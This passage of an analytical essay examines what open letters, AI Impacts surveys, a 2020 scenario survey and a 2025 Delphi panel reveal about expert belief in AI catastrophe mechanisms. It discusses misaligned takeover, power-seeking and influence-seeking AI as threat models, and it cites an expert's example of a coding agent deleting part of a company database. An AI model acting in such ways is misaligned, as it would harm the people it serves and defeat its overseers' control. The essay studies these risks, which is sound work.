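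This is the beginning of a mechanism, but it leaves out how the uncontrolled systems would cause harm. They might seize power, for example, or criminals might use them before anyone had worked out a defence. The letter does not explain its wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who endorsed it, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that its restraint lets people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complains about the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspects that readers will think of today's models breaking into other companies' computers, while signatories mean that future AI might wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous, but thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and right.

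Comments from signatories fit this reading. Dawn Song of Meta writes about AI agents that find and exploit weaknesses in software. Laura Weidinger of Google writes that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Leo Gao of OpenAI fears a deadly race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and thinks people must coordinate to survive. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, also signed. These comments show a wide range of views but not how common each one is. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied an early list of 1,134 signatories, only 70 of whom had left a public comment.

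Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the people building AI as "converging on a chilling consensus", but by one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories were about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the others may have agreed with the letter or never seen it. A letter doesn't record disagreement, but a direct question can. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five experts answered the title question, and three said no. Five people are far too few to represent the field, but a petition would have shown only the two who said yes.

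Broad wording helps organizers gather signatures, but it also makes each signature less informative about specific mechanisms. If people who fear engineered viruses and people who fear a takeover by misaligned AI are equally likely to sign, a signature is no evidence about which group is right.

### Whether different reasons weaken the conclusion

Scientists often trust a result more when different methods lead to it. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen methods of calculating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods used phenomena as different as the blue of the sky, radioactivity and the jittering of tiny particles in water, yet they gave roughly the same answer. This would have been an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls such results robust,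 because a mistake in one method would not undermine the others.

The three experts' agreement might be robust in the same way. One may have studied machine learning, another biological weapons and the third dictatorships. If the second is wrong about weapons, the case for takeover is unaffected. Suppose also that each has studied only her own mechanism and wrote 1% for the others because she knew little about them. A layperson should then trust each expert about her own subject and add up the three estimates of 20% to get 60%. The general claim would then be much better supported than any of the experts realizes.

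But Perrin's methods all measured the same number, and he could accept all of them. The three experts' estimates are about different events, and each expert thinks the other two are badly wrong. If all three have studied every mechanism carefully, two well-informed people reject each mechanism and only one accepts it. If the majority is right every time, the overall risk is only 3%, and the experts agree on 22% only because each has made one mistake and the mistakes happen to be the same size. Miller's condition that several lines of evidence seem to support the claim also fails, since each expert thinks only one of the three lines is any good.

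So the same table could support 60%, 22% or 3%, depending on what the experts know about each other's subjects. Their disagreement weakens the conclusion only a little if they haven't looked at the other mechanisms, but a lot if they have looked and found serious errors.

It also matters whether the experts have evidence for the general claim that is independent of any mechanism. Suppose three doctors agree that a patient is seriously ill. One blames his heart, another his liver and the third an infection, and each thinks the others have misread their tests. Two of the three doctors therefore think each test result is harmless, so if the tests are the only evidence, the patient may well be healthy. But if he has also lost a quarter of his weight and cannot stand up, all three have good reason to think he is ill, even if every diagnosis is wrong.

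To find out which situation an expert is in, one could ask how she would estimate the overall risk if she learned that her favoured mechanism was impossible. The first expert's estimate would fall from 22% to 2.5%, because the other two mechanisms account for only 2% out of the 80% of cases in which no takeover happens. Nearly all her worry therefore depends on takeover. If an expert had divided the 22% equally among the three mechanisms, her estimate would fall only to about 16%. The public statements don't include answers to this kind of question.

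There is some evidence that experts' reasons are often weak as well as different. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature with many bold but poorly supported claims. Some papers, for example, link the danger to machines becoming conscious, which the argument from instrumental convergence does not require. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place, so their finding may not apply to the most careful arguments. But the finding is a reason not to assume that each argument for the conclusion is sound just because there are many.

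Agreement is also weaker evidence if the people who agree were selected for their conclusion. Perrin's results would have been much less persuasive if he had left out every method that gave a different number. The signatories of a statement all accept it, so the variety of their reasons cannot show that people who think about AI in different ways usually reach the same conclusion. To show that, we would need to survey people who were not chosen for their answers.

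Disagreement about reasons usually weakens a recommendation less than it weakens a forecast. Soares points out that if engineers were arguing over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Similarly, if the true overall risk is 3%, the three experts' forecast of 22% is about seven times too high, but they may still be right that preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority.

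## What broad surveys of AI researchers measure

Unlike a public statement, a survey can include people who disagree, as long as its organizers choose whom to ask without knowing their views. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Journalists often cite a single figure from it, usually that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. How much that figure supports a particular risk mechanism depends on who answered, which question they answered, and how AI Impacts combined the answers.

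### Who takes part

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading AI research venues, such as the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%.

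Choosing respondents by their publications largely avoids the selection problem that affects surveys of AI safety specialists. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But most of the others are not specialists in the question, and Field found that many machine learning experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less in the six venues.

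### Four questions about extinction

In the fourth round, respondents' median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked about this outcome in other ways, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 results for four wordings. Respondents answered the last question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

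| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run impact, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

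High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the last question, 38% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with between 41% and 51% on the others.

All of these figures include outcomes other than everyone dying. The first three questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and the fourth mentions extinction only as an example. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a permanent world dictatorship run with AI counts as disempowerment of the species.

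The median answer to the first question doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to guess probabilities in round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%. The median can therefore stay at 5% until half the group answers 10% or more, and then jump. In the fourth round, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% across the three extinction wordings, so the new median only just reached 10%. Calling this a doubling of researchers' fears would greatly overstate the change in their answers.

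### Why the mean is three times the median

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. Suppose ten researchers gave these answers:

0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%.

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same as for the first question in 2023. The middle half of the answers covers about as wide a range as it did in the real survey. The two highest answers make up 120 of the total 162 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the mean. If the highest answer had been 40% instead of 80%, the mean would have dropped to 12.2% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

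The median better describes a typical researcher's answer. The mean gives each person's probability equal weight, which is sensible if the very worried researchers are as likely to be right as anyone else. But the mean is too high if they misunderstood the question, and too low if they alone understood the danger. Reporting the mean of 16% without the median may lead readers to think that most researchers answered near 16%, when more than half answered below 10%.

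### A narrower question with a higher answer

The question about human inability to control AI systems is the closest of the four to misaligned takeover. It covers only some of the catastrophes included in the first question, which asks about AI advances in general, so its probability can't be higher. But its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2% for the first question, and its median was twice as high. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%.

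AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups should have had roughly the same opinions. The difference between their means in 2023 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. No individual contradicted herself, since nobody saw both questions.

Support theory offers one explanation. The phrase "human inability to control" reminds people of a way things could go wrong, which makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. The question is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have read it as "If humans cannot control AI systems, how likely is that to cause extinction?" A researcher who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could still answer 50% to that.

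We can't subtract one answer from the other to find out how much of the risk researchers attribute to loss of control. The figures would imply that loss of control accounts for more than all of the danger, although the same survey shows widespread concern about people using AI to do harm. The question also doesn't mention AI systems that seek power. Humans might instead lose control because events move too fast or because they hand over too many decisions.

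### Scenarios, power-seeking and alignment

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the fourth round, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said the same about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality. The share was 46% for very powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe.

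These answers distinguish between threats, which answers to the extinction questions mostly do not. But a researcher may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues say they cannot separate these reasons. False information is already spreading, so people can be very concerned about it without expecting it to end civilization. The 46% may include researchers who think badly set goals are unlikely but would be disastrous.

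In 2023 AI Impacts asked a question more directly relevant to the power-seeking step of misaligned takeover. Researchers rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent considered only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less likely than not. Grace and colleagues point out that this trait is central to Carlsmith's argument.

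This is weak evidence against misaligned takeover. The median researcher thought it less likely than not that even a few advanced systems would seek power. But someone could give this a 30% chance and still think that takeover was the most serious danger from AI.

Researchers were more receptive to the claim about unintended goals. AI Impacts showed some of them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher can agree with Russell that it will be difficult to give AI systems the right goals and still expect only years of annoying and expensive failures.

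Researchers also disagreed about what to do. In the fourth round, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a slower pace and 34% a faster one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed a great deal since December 2024, though some of the difference could come from differences in the questions.

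### A 5% probability and 3% who are most worried

A University College London survey seems to show less concern about extinction than AI Impacts' work does. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the 3,718 answers, and alignment and control made up 4.0%. People who think fears of extinction are a distraction can cite the 3.4%, while those who share them can cite AI Impacts' median of 5%.

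The share of researchers who name a risk as their main worry is a different measure from the probability they assign to that risk, though both are percentages. For example, 100 researchers might all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of filling the internet with lies. If each of them is most worried about the lies, accurate surveys will find that 0% name extinction as their main worry and that the median probability they assign to extinction is 5%.

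In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. False information was the scenario that most concerned them, with 86% considering it a substantial or extreme concern.

Someone who believes in a 5% chance of extinction should arguably worry about it more than almost anything else, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million, more than any war has killed. If researchers took their 5% as seriously as a doctor's warning of a 5% chance of dying in surgery, more of them would probably have named extinction. Many may have written 5% to mean only that they couldn't rule it out. But people also tend to worry most about harms that are close and that they think they can do something about, so the 3.4% figure doesn't show that the probabilities were insincere.

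The two surveys also reached different people. Grace notes that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. The two numbers would differ even with perfect samples, because a question about a person's greatest worry doesn't measure their other worries.

### Whether the questions shape the answers

After the 2023 round, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to how AI Impacts had framed its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that merely asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Some questions also include a contested assumption. In the one about high-level machine intelligence, respondents must assume that it will exist, so someone who thinks nobody will ever build it still has to say how badly it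 would turn out.

Grace replies that the survey is less focused on extinction than critics suppose. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She also points out that four differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or 10%, which suggests that the result does not depend on the wording of any one question.

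That is a good answer to the charge that a particular wording produced the result, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because all four questions mention extinction. Format also seems to matter. In the question about high-level machine intelligence, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and they gave the worst one 9% on average. When respondents had only to give a probability for extinction or disempowerment, the average was 16.2%. The first figure should be higher if anything, since that question assumes that very powerful machines will exist. Having to assign probability to the other four outcomes may have lowered it.

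A study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. College graduates first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the odds of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. This could be anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to numbers they have just seen. Percentages could also anchor answers, because the smallest whole percentage above zero is one in a hundred.

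Grace doubts that the researchers' real estimates are much lower than the 5% they gave. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would surely round it to 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably compared AI with other rare dangers, gave somewhat higher probabilities than others. She knows of only one study that has found this effect. These are reasonable points about AI researchers, who use numbers every day, but no one has reported testing them with lightning odds.

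The dates researchers predict depend on how the question is framed. In the fourth round, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The date for machines that could do every occupation was 2098. The two achievements are almost the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart. Forecasts also depend on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both questions from the 2023 round and takes medians instead of means, which moves the main forecast from 2047 to 2073.

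The exact percentages deserve little weight. But if respondents regarded the danger as negligible, only a large framing effect would have led about half of them to give it at least a 10% chance.

### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

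Among the researchers who answered, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents held that view, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be below 5%. A gap of nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents would not be very surprising.

Grace's best evidence against such a gap comes from respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong interest in the topic that could have drawn them to the survey, and their median was also 5%. Few people could have quit in protest at the questions, because about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. People who did not respond were also fairly similar to those who did in some respects. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues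 report that most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at only about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up about a tenth of the people contacted.

This makes a large bias towards worried people unlikely. A small one is still possible, since people who share a country and a job can disagree about AI. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent such research from leading to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. People who object to these consequences are probably less worried about extinction than most, so their absence would make the field look more worried than it is. But two people are too few to show how common such refusals are.

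### Whether such probabilities have any basis

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main problem with estimates of extinction risk from AI is that they lack a sound basis, which a perfect sample and neutral wording would not fix. Car insurers can count past accidents, and scientists estimating the chance of an asteroid impact can use the physics of orbits and the record of past impacts. Extinction from AI has no precedent, and no accepted theory predicts how likely it is. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and forecasters can't build a track record because the event can happen at most once.

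They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to regulate a technology implies some view of how dangerous it is.

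Her first reason succeeds because it treats the survey as evidence about researchers' opinions. Her second is only partly convincing. A government could defend requiring companies to report serious accidents whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%, but it would need some view of that chance before banning a technology that might also cure diseases.

The objection that nobody has grounds for saying 10% also applies to 0.01%, so a sceptic cannot use it to show that the risk is negligible. The objection is weaker against judgments about the separate steps of a mechanism, because researchers can test whether current systems pursue unintended goals or resist being switched off. Most of these survey questions ask instead for the probability of extinction from any cause related to AI, which researchers have no comparable way to test.

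### What forecasters expected and what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts for forecasts that can be checked sooner, puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and the public, and compares the answers with events. The median expert expects AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or the car. This strongly supports the general claim that AI will be very important, but it doesn't show whether the impact will be good or bad. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts still fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

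The Institute initially misreported one of the panel's results. It had asked experts about several scenarios for 2030, and reported that they gave the one with rapid AI progress a 23% chance. After a reader objected, the Institute corrected this, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* describes. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, would therefore have given the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it.

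Most of the forecasts that can be checked underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of them with what happened. Todd is a member of the panel and includes his own forecasts, which were for faster progress than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
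| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median in AI Impacts' fourth round) | Apparently September 2026 |

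Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the last outcome, a claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

On most of these questions, researchers expected less progress than occurred, which is evidence against the suspicion that they exaggerate progress because they benefit when AI seems important. The record also shows that a large sample does little to correct a shared mistake. More than a thousand researchers answered AI Impacts' survey, and if the solution holds up, their median date for the maths problem was wrong by 28 years. Surveying another thousand would probably have produced much the same date.

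Researchers who underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated the risk of catastrophe. If someone thinks takeover is unlikely mainly because she expects highly capable AI to be a century away, faster progress should raise her estimate. But if she already expected such systems to arrive eventually and doubts that they would seek power, faster progress in mathematics should mostly change when she expects the question to be settled. She might also worry that developers will have less time to make the systems safe. Forecasters who were wrong about test scores were right about growth and employment, so a mistake about what AI can do does not always lead to a mistake about its effects on society.

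Researchers do not seem to have closely connected their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive with their estimates of its risks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their arrival forecast moved thirteen years earlier. But their mean probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and their mean probability that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly fell from 14% to 9%.

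## What surveys on particular threat models have found

Most surveys of AI researchers ask how likely a very bad outcome is without specifying its cause. A few smaller studies have asked specialists in AI risk about particular threats. These studies come closer to addressing mechanisms such as misaligned takeover, but few of their questions ask for the probability of a mechanism, and some do not ask for any probability.

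### Five scenarios in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Clarke and his colleagues wanted to know which stories about AI catastrophe these specialists believed, since critics had attacked the best-known ones and other writers had proposed new ones, often only in blog posts. The answers are six years old, so they are better evidence of how specialists can disagree than of what specialists think today.

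The researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the one that had happened. They could also assign some probability to "other scenarios".

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world |
| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
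| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence |
| War | Humans destroy their own prospects in a war that developments in AI made worse |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

Superintelligence and influence-seeking are both versions of misaligned takeover. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals is less familiar. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, gives the example of a robot police officer that is told to lower the crime rate and makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes.

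Respondents gave the five scenarios similar probabilities. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each, and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages were somewhat higher, between 15% and 18% for each of the five, so the two versions of misaligned takeover together received about a third of the probability. The respondents had made AI risk their career, and at the time the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the rest.

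Few of the researchers thought the scenarios were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the six options a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The researchers were therefore divided, but far less than if they had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, which would have made that distance about 28 points.

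The researchers were also unsure of their answers. The median researcher rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had picked answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die. The most popular option was "other", and the researchers put a fifth or more of the probability on mechanisms that were not on the list. Some described the scenarios they had in mind, and nobody had published an account of most of them.

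The survey measured each mechanism's share of the risk of an AI catastrophe, which surveys of overall risk leave out. But these shares don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten, which had seen the unpublished full results, reports that the researchers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. Two researchers who both gave superintelligence a tenth of the probability could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand on how likely the superintelligence scenario was. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put it at about 1%.

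Astral Codex Ten also mentions a slight tendency for people to worry most about scenarios from their own field. People in policy jobs gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical jobs gave more to AI systems that optimize for the wrong thing, by roughly 15% to 10%. They may have known more about those dangers or chosen their jobs because of them.

One result partly avoids this problem. Clarke and his colleagues asked the researchers how their views had changed since they entered the field, and 69% said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely. This helps to separate learning from selection, since these people had every opportunity to become more convinced, and it counts somewhat against that scenario. But many may simply have decided that another catastrophe would come first, and the survey would have missed anyone who had lost interest in the subject altogether.

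Clarke and his colleagues also defined the outcome broadly, counting any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if someone had built it. The organizers had intended to include such cases but agreed that they should have said so, and acknowledged that the scenarios may overlap. The survey is good evidence that specialists in 2020 had no shared account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, but its percentages are too uncertain to show which account was the most popular.

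### A panel on 24 risks

The largest study of particular threats is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi panel held between September and November 2025. The panel recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

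For each risk, experts individually divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought things would get over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

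| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

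The 17% for misalignment is a calculation from the reported fall of 8 percentage points to 9%.

The 17% probability that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 covers much milder outcomes than the 10% median in surveys of AI researchers, which was for extinction or similar disempowerment with no deadline. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage that is hard to price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is the easiest to reach, and Carlsmith estimates that it is lower than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. An expert could assign the full 17% to a faulty AI agent corrupting the records of several large banks and still think human extinction impossible.

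Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that their examples may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule seems closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

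Their main result is that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is also easy to misread, because the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 would cause one. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if the same event would set off all of them. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, which would put the chance between those two figures.

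### What "dangerous capabilities" includes

The risk with the highest probability in the table, dangerous capabilities, is the least informative about mechanisms. The definition the experts read listed deception, weapons development, persuasion, hacking and a system's ability to spread copies of itself, among others, and said these could cause mass harm because of "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". MIT Sloan's summary of the study adds the centralization of power. Experts who fear terrorists, experts who fear a takeover and experts who fear an accident would therefore all rate this risk highly.

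The experts' written comments suggest that they had different threats in mind. One cited drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine as severe harm that had already occurred. Another was thinking of specialized biology models that could help someone build a weapon. A third mentioned AI agents with access to software tools, openly available models, and help for novices with cyberattacks and weapons. Only some of these involve an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes.

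The category also overlaps with the one below it. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so it would be a mistake to add the 21.5% to the 21.0%. The published percentages don't rule out the extreme case, in which nearly all of the 21.5% comes from experts thinking about people who use AI to make weapons, and the two figures are estimates of the same danger.

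Misalignment is narrower, but it is still a class of threat. The definition covers AI systems that act in conflict with human goals or ethical standards, either because of mistakes in training or because they use manipulation and deception to seek power. One expert cited a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database while working through its own checklist, and imagined the chaos if the same thing had happened to a database of airline passengers. He also described a system that creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a human problem. Another expert expected sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. A third thought a single superintelligent system was unlikely within five years and expected many small misalignments among systems with narrow tasks, such as managing a power grid. A few denied that AI systems have goals of their own. A takeover like the one Carlsmith describes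 is only one of the possibilities these experts had in mind, and given the five-year limit, it may not have been the main one.

Saeri and colleagues note in a footnote that experts who rated the same risk may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. They return to this problem in the study's limitations, saying that broad categories may have hidden important distinctions. The weapons and cyberattacks category, for instance, includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. Splitting the categories further would have required more ratings from experts who already had many to give.

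### How far the panel agreed

A Delphi panel does not necessarily end in consensus. Saeri and colleagues applied a strict test of consensus to two of their questions, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. For the severity of the risks, they reported averages and applied no such test.

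The experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm, more than about the probability of less severe outcomes. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization were among the risks they disagreed about more, because none of them has a historical record on which to base an estimate.

The published figures suggest how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, not the range of opinion. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise rated the risk, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since no rating can be below 0%, many of the experts must have been far below 21.5%, with a minority far above it.

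When all the experts on the panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk got votes from as many as 30% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and dangerous capabilities with 21.6%.

The averages may also be too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and letting experts rate only their own subjects probably increased this bias, since someone who has spent years on misalignment is likely to take it more seriously than experts in other fields do. The experts also read each other's comments between rounds, so their final ratings were not independent in Condorcet's sense, although the comments may have corrected some misunderstandings.

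The study supports a modest conclusion about classes of threat. Specialists on misuse, misalignment and concentrated power each gave their own subject a substantial chance of causing severe harm by 2030, and they thought sensible precautions would reduce that chance by between a third and a half. The panel did not have to agree on how the harm would happen.

### Where safety leaders want more work

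The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covered priorities and overall risk. Its organizers surveyed people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, and published the answers of the 59 who gave permission.

The respondents' median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI. Most respondents probably had it in mind, but one wrote that most of his probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

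Disempowerment caused even more confusion. One leader put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but added that it might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore includes both outcomes that some respondents dread and outcomes that others could accept.

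The organizers then asked whether people who work on existential risks should, on the current margin, put more or fewer resources into various problems. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to set up something like a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned takeover scored −0.14.

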